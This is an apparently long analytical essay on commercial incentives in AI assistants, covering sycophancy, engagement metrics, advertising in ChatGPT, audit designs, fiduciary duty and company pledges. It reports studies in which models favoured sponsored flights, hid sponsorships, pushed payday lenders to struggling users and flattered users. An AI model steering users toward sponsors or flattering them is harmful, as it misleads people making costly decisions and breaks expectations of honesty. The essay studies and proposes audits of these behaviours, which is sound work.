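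These results fit together if people like validation, especially about their personal lives, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users prefer. A company that follows user preferences would then have little reason to make its assistant either more or less flattering. The withdrawn GPT-4o update may have gone past that level for many users. Some of the people quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) stopped using AI for emotional matters after noticing the flattery, and many suspected that companies used it deliberately to keep them engaged.

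An average can hide a small group of heavy users who want much more validation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This may be because people who are already attached both write such messages and talk for longer. But a model trained to prolong conversations could learn to express romantic interest whether or not such messages lengthen them. *Position* (2026), which calls for models designed around well-being, describes a related danger, that people who are starting to lose touch with reality may take ordinary words of support as confirmation of their beliefs.

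Return visits are a particularly poor sign of benefit for companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that those who used their chatbot most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it at the second survey. It also links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Lonely people may use companions more, so the study can't show which came first. Either way, a company that judged its product by retention would count these users as successes.

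### Other measures of success

A company could judge its assistant by what it did for people. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Measure | What it rewards | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Code that runs, or a form that the tax office accepts | People who gave up count as finished |
| Fewer turns | Answers without padding or teasing endings | The assistant skips a question it needed to ask, or crams ten paragraphs into one reply |
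| Later regret | Advice that people still value a week later | People who never discover that the advice was bad don't regret it |
| Outcomes after some weeks | Advice that worked, such as insurance that paid a claim | The company follows up mainly on easy cases, or the assistant avoids hard ones |

How a company earns money affects which of these measures it will be tempted to misuse. An ad-funded company could count a purchase as a completed task, so an assistant that correctly told a traveller to buy nothing would be scored as failing. A subscription company saves computing by reducing the number of turns, so it could cut too many and call the result efficiency. In the insurance example, asking first about existing health conditions takes an extra turn, but that turn may be the most valuable part of the conversation.

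Developers should therefore use the number of turns only to choose between answers that are equally accurate and complete. Reviewers can judge accuracy and completeness from a sample of conversations, with users' permission, if they don't know which version wrote each answer or how either version affected revenue.

Regret surveys would catch some flattery that feels good at the time. A week later, a company could ask a random sample of users, including those who have since left, whether they would want the same advice again. But the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they were right, so many of them might report no regret about a friendship they failed to repair. Surveys work better when the consequences are easy to see, as when someone returns a mattress.

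Checking outcomes is the most informative of the four and the slowest. Suppose 10% of people who follow some kind of advice have a bad result, and a new version lowers that to 9%. The company would need results from about 13,500 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one person in 20 answers a follow-up message, it would have to contact about 270,000 people per version. That is feasible for ChatGPT but not for a small competitor. Checking outcomes also requires the company to record who asked for advice about what, which some users won't want.

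Engineers can't wait weeks for a score every time they adjust a model, so they will still train on quicker signals, including user ratings. They should keep the regret and outcome measures out of training and use them only to decide whether a version is good enough to release. A model trained on a measure also learns that measure's faults, as YouTube found with clicks and then with watch time.

### Whether wanting users to return is a conflict of interest

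A company can improve its measures and still have a reason to ignore them when acting on them could reduce revenue. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that having such a reason is a problem in itself, even if no user is harmed.

A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. Lange argues that an assistant's developer can take on this role because it controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check its decisions, and they come to rely on it over months of use. Lange adds that the developer invites this reliance by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user.

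A fiduciary has a duty of loyalty. A trustee who invests a child's money in a business she partly owns has broken this duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgment while she has something to gain. By the same reasoning, a developer that profits from engagement and also decides how the assistant responds has a conflict of interest whenever the response that increases engagement is not the one that is best for the user.

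Lange applies this to three kinds of measure. Signals that track the user's benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the scores reward flattery and doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a clear conflict.

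A company must remove such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgment, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model, and by having outsiders review the training. Lange concludes that if this also fails, the company must stop the conflicted activity. This conclusion is severe because he also thinks it is hard, with current methods, to separate engagement from what developers train their models to do.

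The argument also applies to subscriptions, because Lange's definition covers retention. Under a flat fee, a company earns nothing from extra turns but still profits from renewals. Netflix worked to increase viewing under a flat fee because viewing predicted who would stay. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude, but it too sells subscriptions that people can cancel. A flat fee also creates another conflict of interest, because the company saves money when it spends less on answering hard questions. Lange focuses on engagement and doesn't discuss this conflict, though a duty of loyalty would cover it.

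The argument might seem to condemn even a dentist who wants patients to come back, which few people would call a breach of duty. Lange allows developers to have commercial interests as long as they don't put them ahead of users' interests. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the trustee, who is in breach however well the investment turns out. The two fit together better if the breach lies in letting the interest guide the decision. A dentist may hope for repeat business, but would be in breach if they tested different diagnoses on thousands of patients and kept the ones that brought the most patients back. A/B tests that judge an assistant by return visits are uncomfortably similar.

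On this reading, a subscription company can use renewal figures to set prices and plan its spending, but shouldn't use them to train the model or choose which version to release. The company would lose some information this way, since people return to an assistant partly because it is useful, as OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times. Measures of completed tasks and later regret can supply much of that information without rewarding the company for flattery.

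Lange argues that a developer breaks its duty of good faith if it makes an existing assistant push back more often, without users' agreement, because it has decided this is better for them. This is persuasive about tone, and a company can let people choose a warmer or blunter style. But someone who asks for advice can reasonably expect to hear about a serious risk whichever style they have chosen, so the argument is less persuasive about substance.

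The real test of a company's commitment to honesty is whether it will release a more honest version of its assistant that loses customers. If a company has 10 million subscribers at $20 a month and the honest version lowers renewals from 92% to 90%, releasing it costs $4 million in the first month. Lange proposes that companies record their reasons for such decisions in a form outsiders can review. Outsiders could then see whether the company had ever accepted such a loss.

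## Testing whether the answers have changed

Outsiders rarely see how a company trains its assistant or chooses between versions, but they can collect its answers and compare them. OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence in a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, reporting "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it gave no figures and didn't explain how it had measured trust.

Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring honesty because people lose trust only over steering they notice, and few people noticed it in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments. Suppose sponsors influence the answers given to one user in ten, a fifth of those users notice, and half of those who notice lose trust. The share of users who trust the assistant then falls by one percentage point, which a company could easily mistake for noise. Trust can also fall while the answers stay honest, since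 some people dislike any advertising.

In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI calls protecting people's trust its "North Star". The October account of its ad system, which EconoTimes summarised, is better evidence of honesty, but it only describes how the system is designed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of answers with and without ads.

### A procedure for outsiders

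A university or consumer group could run such a comparison as follows.

1. Write about 220 questions and the rules for scoring the answers. Give a dated copy to a third party, and keep the questions secret until the test is over so that the company can't prepare for them.
2. Choose the brands to track. For each advertiser, pick a similar brand that doesn't advertise.
3. Open matched accounts on plans with and without ads, with the same location, language and settings.
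4. Put each question to all the accounts at the same time, in a new chat with memory off. Repeat this on several days.
5. Recruit a few advertisers who will switch their campaigns on and off in randomly chosen weeks.
6. Run the whole set again after any change to the ads.
7. Remove the ads, dates and plan names, shuffle the answers and have people score them.

The questions should sound like those ordinary users ask. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,528 real requests for commercial advice from public chat records. These would be a good starting point, although the people in those records are unusually interested in technology. An auditor should add questions to which the honest answer is to buy nothing, and questions where the answer must include a particular fact, such as an insurer's exclusion for heart conditions.

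The wording of an auditor's questions can hide the steering they are meant to detect. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told models to favour sponsored flights, then had the user ask for a neutral comparison table and the cheapest acceptable flight. Across ten models, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. An audit made up of such questions could therefore clear an assistant that steers users who ask less carefully.

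The auditor also has to use the app itself. Querying a model through its API is easier, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app and API shared only 12% of the websites they cited when asked the same question moments apart. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also found that chatbots scored lower than the corresponding APIs on the same prompts. The paper comes with a free tool that sends questions through the chatbots' websites.

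Repeating each question matters because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked a question twice, about 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. If each answer names five products, they share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser is almost no evidence that its answers have changed.

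### What each comparison can isolate

| Comparison | What a difference might reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Free with ads and Free with ads turned off | An effect of ads within one plan | Lower message limits and perhaps fewer features without ads |
| Go and Plus | An effect of ads on paying users | A different model, or more computing per answer |
| A brand's campaign on and off, in random weeks | An effect of that brand's advertising | Chance, if there are only a few weeks |
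| Before and after a change to the ads | An effect on all plans at once | Model updates, news and new products |
| ChatGPT and an ad-free assistant, over several years | A slow drift in ChatGPT's answers | Either company's other changes to its model |

Comparing Free with Plus is one of the least informative tests, because the plans differ in much more than ads. In early 2026, for example, Plus could take into account twice as much text at once as Free. A service may also switch to a weaker model when someone reaches a usage limit, so the auditor should keep every account well below the lowest limit and record which model the app displays. The app doesn't always display one. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, they had to ask it which model it was and couldn't verify the reply.

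Brands that don't advertise help separate the effect of ads from the effect of the model. Suppose Free accounts mention Northway, the insurer that advertises, in 25% of answers and Plus accounts mention it in 20%. If Eastgate, a similar insurer that doesn't advertise, appears in 24% of Free answers and 19% of Plus answers, the free model probably just names more insurers. If Eastgate appears in 20% on both plans, ads become a much more likely explanation.

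Randomly switching campaigns on and off gives stronger evidence, because the weeks with and without ads then differ only by chance, apart from the ads themselves. If payments affect the answers through the ad system, mentions of Northway should rise on the plans with ads while its campaign is running, and stay the same on Plus.

If answers with a Northway ad underneath mention Northway more often, that alone doesn't show that the ads changed the answers. The assistant may have mentioned Northway first, and the ad system may have matched an ad to it. Microsoft's Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose ads, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), and ChatGPT's system also draws on the conversation.

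Comparisons between plans can't detect a change that affects every plan. If OpenAI trained a model shared by all plans to give longer product comparisons because they bring in more clicks, answers on Free and Plus would change together. An auditor could detect this only by comparing current answers with ones saved earlier, and would still struggle to separate the influence of ads from ordinary model updates.

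Auditors can no longer collect answers from before February 2026, but they will be able to compare answers before and after later changes. OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and mid-August, when it began to allow some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In October it was testing display ads, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Testing More Ads In ChatGPT*. An auditor who asks the same questions every month will have a recent baseline for the next change.

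### How many answers are enough

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in mentions of a sponsored brand from 20% to 25%. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

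Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per group. Asking 220 questions five times each would be enough.

Smaller effects take far more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 290 answers per group, but a rise from 20% to 21% takes more than 25,000. The campaign test also takes more, because it compares the change on a plan with ads to the change on a plan without them. Detecting a five-point effect this way takes about 2,100 answers in each of four groups.

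The formula treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. An auditor who asked one question 1,090 times would learn a lot about that question but little about any other, so it is better to ask many questions and compare the answers to each one across the two groups. The auditor should also spread the questions over many accounts, in case one account gets unusual answers.

Choosing the brands in advance also prevents selective reporting. An auditor who tests 100 brands at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if no sponsor has any influence, and a newspaper might report only those five.

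A test that finds no difference could still have missed a small one. If Northway appears in 20% of 1,090 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 percentage points. The auditor could reasonably rule out a five-point rise but not a two-point one, which would still be worth a lot of money to an insurer. OpenAI could detect much smaller effects by withholding ads from a random sample of free users and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

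### Scoring the answers

Counting mentions is a reasonable start, but an assistant can mention Northway to warn against it. Scorers should also record which brand the answer recommends and whether it gives the price, includes the facts on the auditor's list, and says that the user may not need to buy anything.

Scorers shouldn't know which plan an answer came from, because someone who expects ads to corrupt advice will tend to find corruption in answers from the plan with ads. Removing the ads takes care. Copilot introduces its ads with a passage explaining their connection to the conversation, and a scorer could mistake that passage for part of the answer.

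Researchers often use a language model to score thousands of answers, and the choice of model can change the result by more than the effect they are looking for. Maier and colleagues used three models to judge whether each of the same 1,000 replies recommended the sponsored flight. The measured rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early run, one scoring model reached its output limit while reasoning, before it could give a judgment, and the measured rate was 4.7%.

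Some judgements are also much harder than others. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' study, a model and human scorers agreed closely on which products an answer recommended, but they agreed barely more than expected by chance on whether it presented them as an unranked list. An auditor should therefore have people score a sample by hand, use the same scoring model for every group, and publish the code along with the answers.

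### A ready set of tests

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe seven situations in which a company's interest conflicts with the user's, and test how models behave in them. They covered 23 models and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user income.

Most of the tests involve a travel assistant. In its instructions, the researchers tell it that the company earns commission from certain airlines, picked at random for each trial, and encourage but don't require it to favour those airlines. In the main test, the assistant has to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

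| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight when the user had chosen another | 100% | 88% | 80% | Figures conflict |
| Described that sponsored flight more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
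| Left out the price | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Promoted a study service after solving the user's maths problem | 47% | 0% | 31% or 39% | 25% |
| Promoted a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% | 71% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

The figures are averaged across incomes and reasoning settings, and the third, fourth and fifth rows cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. For two cells, the paper gives different figures in different places.

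A single score would hide large differences between behaviors. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the four models to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never promoted the lender, yet it hardly ever disclosed a sponsorship. Across all the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. That rate is less certain than the others, because Maier and colleagues' three scoring models disagreed badly about disclosure. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so checking the replies for factual errors would not have revealed the missing disclosures.

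The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the richer users. The paper gives both 0% and 27% for the poorer ones, but only 0% fits the model's overall average of 37%. Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no distinction between the two groups. Richer users gain nothing from paying double for a similar flight, even if sparing poorer users may seem considerate.

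These rates don't estimate how often ChatGPT favours its advertisers. Wu and colleagues asked the models to favour sponsors, whereas OpenAI says that the model writing ChatGPT's answers has no information about which ad will appear. The results apply more directly to a travel site or shop that tells its own assistant to favour sponsors. They also suggest that a company can't rely on an instruction to protect users, because GPT-5.1 usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after the researchers told it to consider only the customer's interests.

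An auditor can adapt the tests to ChatGPT by leaving out the request. The auditor could describe two flights with similar schedules, one from an airline that advertises on ChatGPT and one from an airline that doesn't, and ask which to book. Randomly swapping the prices and details between the airlines would keep either one from consistently having the better flight. ChatGPT might still prefer the advertiser because it is better known, so the auditor would also need to compare answers across ChatGPT plans or switch the ad campaign on and off.

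Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models, but only on ones with openly available weights. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of trials, and a larger Qwen model released in April did so in 73%. They also retested GPT-4o, which recommended it in 45% of trials, compared with the roughly 71% implied by Wu and colleagues' results. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Such a change could mislead an auditor comparing answers before and after a change to the ads. Neither study covers the leading companies' newest models from late 2026.

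### Audits since the ads began

No published audit yet seems to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. The closest is by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. In September 2026, soon after OpenAI extended ads to 31 European markets, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 product questions, three times each, from the Netherlands.

When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. ChatGPT called some product the best in 73% of its answers. Such confident advice would make any sponsor's influence more valuable, but the study can't show whether ads influenced the answers, because it used only logged-out accounts and had no earlier answers for comparison. Its results provide a baseline for later audits.

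*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, examined GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts. Only about 1% contained phrases that push for a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". This is mildly reassuring about pushy language, but an assistant can also steer someone by leaving out the cheaper option.

Other studies have looked at the ads instead of the answers. Friedler and colleagues studied who sees them, and SE Ranking studied how often they appear. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that about 14% of the ads SE Ranking found were unrelated to the prompt, and that the share was above 50% for relationships and for news and politics.

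Those misplaced ads could provide a simple first test. A mattress ad under advice about a breakup probably wasn't placed there because the answer mentioned mattresses. If the advice also named the mattress brand, that would be hard to explain unless advertising had influenced the answer. Anyone who has saved both the ads and the answers could search for such cases now. Finding none would rule out only the crudest kind of influence.

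Researchers in Europe may soon be able to run better tests. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The most useful data would show which model wrote each answer, what instructions it received and whether the user's plan carried ads. Researchers could then compare answers from the same model on different plans, which nobody can do reliably from outside the company.

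## Making a funding promise hold

An auditor can check a promise only if it is specific enough to break. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published promises about advertising that left room for changes users might not expect.

### What the two companies promised

In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argued that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. It set out five principles:

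- Mission alignment: advertising always supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads don't influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are always separate and labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data, and will always have a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
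- Long-term value: OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

In February, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would give a company a reason to increase how long people use an assistant and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also argued that advertising tends to gain influence once a company's revenue targets depend on it. It conceded that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently.

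Each company's position suits its business. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, and internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic concentrates on businesses and developers, so it gives up less by refusing ads. It also competed with OpenAI by promoting its refusal in a Super Bowl commercial, which Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) calls a "not-so-subtle swipe".

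OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions of people who can't pay. Claude does have a free plan, and Anthropic says it may add cheaper plans and regional prices. But Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and refusing ads leaves Anthropic with less money to reach more people.

OpenAI's promise about time spent is weaker than it looks. OpenAI gives up fairly little by making it, because it charges for most of its ad campaigns by the click or by an outcome such as a purchase. The promise also leaves out return visits, which OpenAI was already using as a key measure of success in 2025. It could keep conversations short and still design ChatGPT to bring people back five times a day. Anthropic mentions both time spent and return visits, but its subscriptions also reward return visits, so refusing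 ads removes only part of the incentive.

### Changes of position

In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort", according to Tubefilter (2026). He said that ads put a company's incentives at odds with its users', and that OpenAI planned to have richer people pay so that others could use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic now funds Claude in a similar way. Altman never promised to avoid ads, but anyone who relied on his remarks to predict OpenAI's plans would have been wrong within two years. AdExchanger reported that by June 2026 the company was describing itself as "clearly in the advertising business now".

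Google has also moved toward ads. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but by December Google was hiring someone to build them. Perplexity dropped its ads, and its executives said ads could make users doubt the answers. Its ads had never earned much, so it lost little revenue by dropping them. OpenAI would find that much harder, because its ad business is large and growing quickly.

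Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the ad test began, made a similar argument in The New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the business the company was building would give it strong reasons to override its own rules.

### What changed between February and October

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
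| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on Free and Go in the United States | Logged-out users too, with ads on sale in 89 countries |
| Where ads appear | Below an answer | Also during image generation, and in sponsored agents after a click (both tests) |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count |
| Topics without ads | "Sensitive or regulated topics", including health | Sensitive topics, including personal health |
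| How advertisers pay | Per thousand views | Per thousand views, per click or for an outcome |
| What advertisers can measure | Views and clicks | Also purchases and sign-ups after a click |

The programme widened, as OpenAI had said it would. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first ads looked harmless, much like Google's and Facebook's early ones, but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats, objectives and ways of buying. By August, OpenAI had also added custom audiences, according to its announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On other ad platforms, these are usually lists of customers that an advertiser supplies. In February, OpenAI had promised safeguards against narrow targeting. Custom audiences are compatible with that promise if OpenAI requires them to be large enough, but the announcement gives no minimum size.

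OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its rules on which conversations can carry ads. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew, for *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, that suitable cases might include general questions about diet or budgeting. Around the same time, OpenAI added personal health conversations to its list of sensitive contexts. The November version of its *Ad policies* also bars ads from conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

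These exceptions can be hard to apply. The policy lets approved American advertisers sell insurance, and a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out an ad. Northway could therefore advertise to the traveller with a heart condition if OpenAI's software treated the mention of it as a passing reference.

OpenAI publishes a list of changes with its ad policies, so changes to the policies are fairly easy to follow. Its launch announcement is less reliable. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) noted that OpenAI had updated that post three times by August without correcting the sentence that said ads would be kept away from all "sensitive or regulated topics". Someone who read only the announcement would think the old rule still applied.

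The five principles have changed less. In the version on its help page, OpenAI now says that users will always have a free option without ads, a stronger promise than January's ad-free paid plan. OpenAI also leaves out the sentence saying that it optimises answers for what is most helpful. The page links to the full principles, so this looks like a summary rather than a retreat. But the missing sentence matters because it is the only part of the answer independence principle that covers commercial influences other than ads.

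The February announcement ends with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The promises about time spent and putting trust ahead of revenue aren't on that list, although they are still on the help page.

The privacy principle is narrower than many users may assume. Under its American privacy policy of April 30, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners to target ads elsewhere, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI can do both without selling data to advertisers or showing them anyone's chats. PPC Land also reports that OpenAI has an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026, the kind of target Anthropic had warned about.

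Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand has held up well for formats, topics and data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has let sponsors into its assistant's answers.

### Ways to bind a company

A public pledge is the easiest commitment to make and to withdraw. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, objects that OpenAI's principles describe its present approach without committing it to keep them. This objection is too harsh on the parts where OpenAI says "always", but OpenAI attaches no penalty to breaking even those. Anthropic says that Claude "will remain ad-free" but promises only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach", so it could start showing ads the same day it announced the change.

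Better wording would make a pledge harder to escape. A company could write:

> Nobody can pay to change which products the assistant mentions, how it ranks them or what it says about them. Commissions can't change these either, and the same rule applies to our own products. We don't use ad or sales revenue to train models or to choose which ones to release. We will give a year's notice before changing any of this.

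This covers several gaps in the current promises. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish and says that users should initiate them, but doesn't say in its post whether it might take a commission. In September, OpenAI reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. That rule concerns ads rather than answers, but it shows that OpenAI has its own interests in what users buy, as Google did when it favoured its shopping service.

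A contract can add to the cost of breaking a funding promise. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a plan without ads, and the company owes each of them a month's fee if it introduces ads. Introducing ads would then cost it $200 million. If ads earned $10 a year from each subscriber, the company would need two years to make that back, even if nobody cancelled.

A contract term works for a promise that customers can see the company break. It works less well for a promise to keep answers independent of payments, because a subscriber would struggle to prove that a payment had influenced a recommendation. Companies also tend to reserve the right to change their standard terms. A large business customer can negotiate to remove that right, but a free user can't.

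Separating teams and data makes it harder for people inside the company to break the promise. The NYU Stern centre wants regulators to require a strict division between staff who optimise ads and staff who work on the model's behaviour. But both groups usually answer to the same chief executive. dfewer points out that Google has put search and ads under the same senior leadership, which creates pressure that separate software can't remove.

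Outside audits help with promises that users can't check. In June dfewer noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it audits answer independence or what independent verification would involve. In October OpenAI announced that it was developing pilots with two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These cover "brand suitability", or whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a conversation. A conversation could pass these checks even if the answer above the ad was slanted in the advertiser's favour. An auditor of answer independence would need to see the model's instructions and training signals, and to publish findings without the company's approval. Even then, an auditor paid by the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

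A company can also write a commitment into its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so users can't. A broad purpose can also support opposite decisions about ads. OpenAI says that ads serve its mission by widening access, while Anthropic connects its public benefit mission with expanding access without them. A charter would be more binding if it stated the specific promise and required trustees with no financial stake to approve dropping it. Those trustees could still agree to drop it if the company were running out of money.

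### What the law requires

American law gives OpenAI's promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, which include misleading statements that matter to consumers' choices. If OpenAI sold influence over answers while telling users that ads didn't affect them, the FTC could act without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The commission also treats an ad as deceptive if its format hides that it is an ad, so an unlabelled sponsored recommendation could break the law even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

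Enforcement is weaker than the rule. The FTC has to find out about the deception first, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this part of the Act. Users can't sue under the Act, though state consumer laws sometimes let them sue. The law also doesn't stop a company from openly changing its policy for the future. If managers ask for longer product comparisons because those attract clicks, lawyers could argue for years about whether "ads" influenced the answers.

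The European Union has more specific rules. Its law on unfair commercial practices bans undisclosed payment for higher rankings in search results and paid promotion disguised as editorial content. An assistant that secretly put a paying insurer first would probably break at least one of these rules. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative AI techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it is unlikely to cover a slanted mattress recommendation.

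The Digital Services Act goes further by placing additional duties on very large search engines, which now include ChatGPT. These duties start four months after designation, so they should apply from around the end of December. OpenAI will then have to keep a public, searchable record of its ads in the EU, including who paid for them and whom they targeted. It must also assess the risks its service creates and pay for a yearly independent audit. The ad records would show auditors which brands to track and when their campaigns ran, though none of these measures directly tests whether answers are independent of advertisers.

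In the United States, Senator Ed Markey's proposed Youth AI Privacy Act concerns young people. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. A law could make that kind of protection harder to withdraw, but one limited to young users wouldn't protect an adult choosing insurance.

dfewer proposes broader rules, modelled on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider shouldn't favour some traffic for commercial reasons. The law would ban undisclosed commercial influence on answers, require separate systems and independent audits, and allow ads based on profiling only if the user opts in. These rules would turn most of OpenAI's voluntary promises into obligations. They would be hardest to enforce where the influence comes from a company's choice of which skills to improve, since no advertiser pays for a particular answer.

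### A duty to act for the user

Some researchers want assistants' makers to owe users a fiduciary duty, as lawyers and doctors do. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that no such duty currently covers conversational agents. Lange bases the duty on the developer's control over the assistant and the user's reliance on it. Erickson bases it on design, arguing that a company that makes software seem attentive and competent to advise should accept an adviser's responsibilities.

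Erickson's proposal would require an assistant to disclose conflicts of interest. Where disclosure wasn't enough, the company would have to eliminate the conflict or have the assistant decline to answer. If payday lenders funded the company, the assistant would say so when someone asked about small-business loans. The test would be whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. The company could still pursue engagement, but only when it didn't conflict with the user's interests.

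One objection to a duty of loyalty is that software is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that the duty can fall on the company, and that a hammer doesn't give personal advice on every part of someone's life. Another objection is that an assistant with this duty might become overbearing and, for example, refuse to discuss vaping. Erickson would let it explain the risks and still give the information, as a good adviser might, but admits that it will be hard to decide which harms the assistant should prevent.

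Relying on disclosure is a more serious weakness. Labels and a warning did little to protect people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments, so a fiduciary duty that a company could satisfy with a label would be much weaker than a ban on paid influence. Basing the duty on human-like design also creates a loophole, since a company could make its assistant sound more mechanical and keep slanting its recommendations. Lange's emphasis on control and reliance is a better basis for a law because it would also cover mechanical-sounding assistants, which can mislead people too.

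### A checklist for judging a promise

1. Does it cover all payments, including commissions and the company's interest in its own products, or only ads?
2. Does it cover how the company trains and selects its models, including for return visits?
3. Which plans does it cover, and for how long?
4. How much notice must the company give before changing it, and does it publish old versions?
5. Who outside the company can check it, and can they publish what they find?
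6. What does the company lose if it breaks the promise, and who can make it pay?
7. How much of the company's revenue would it have to give up to keep its word in a bad year?
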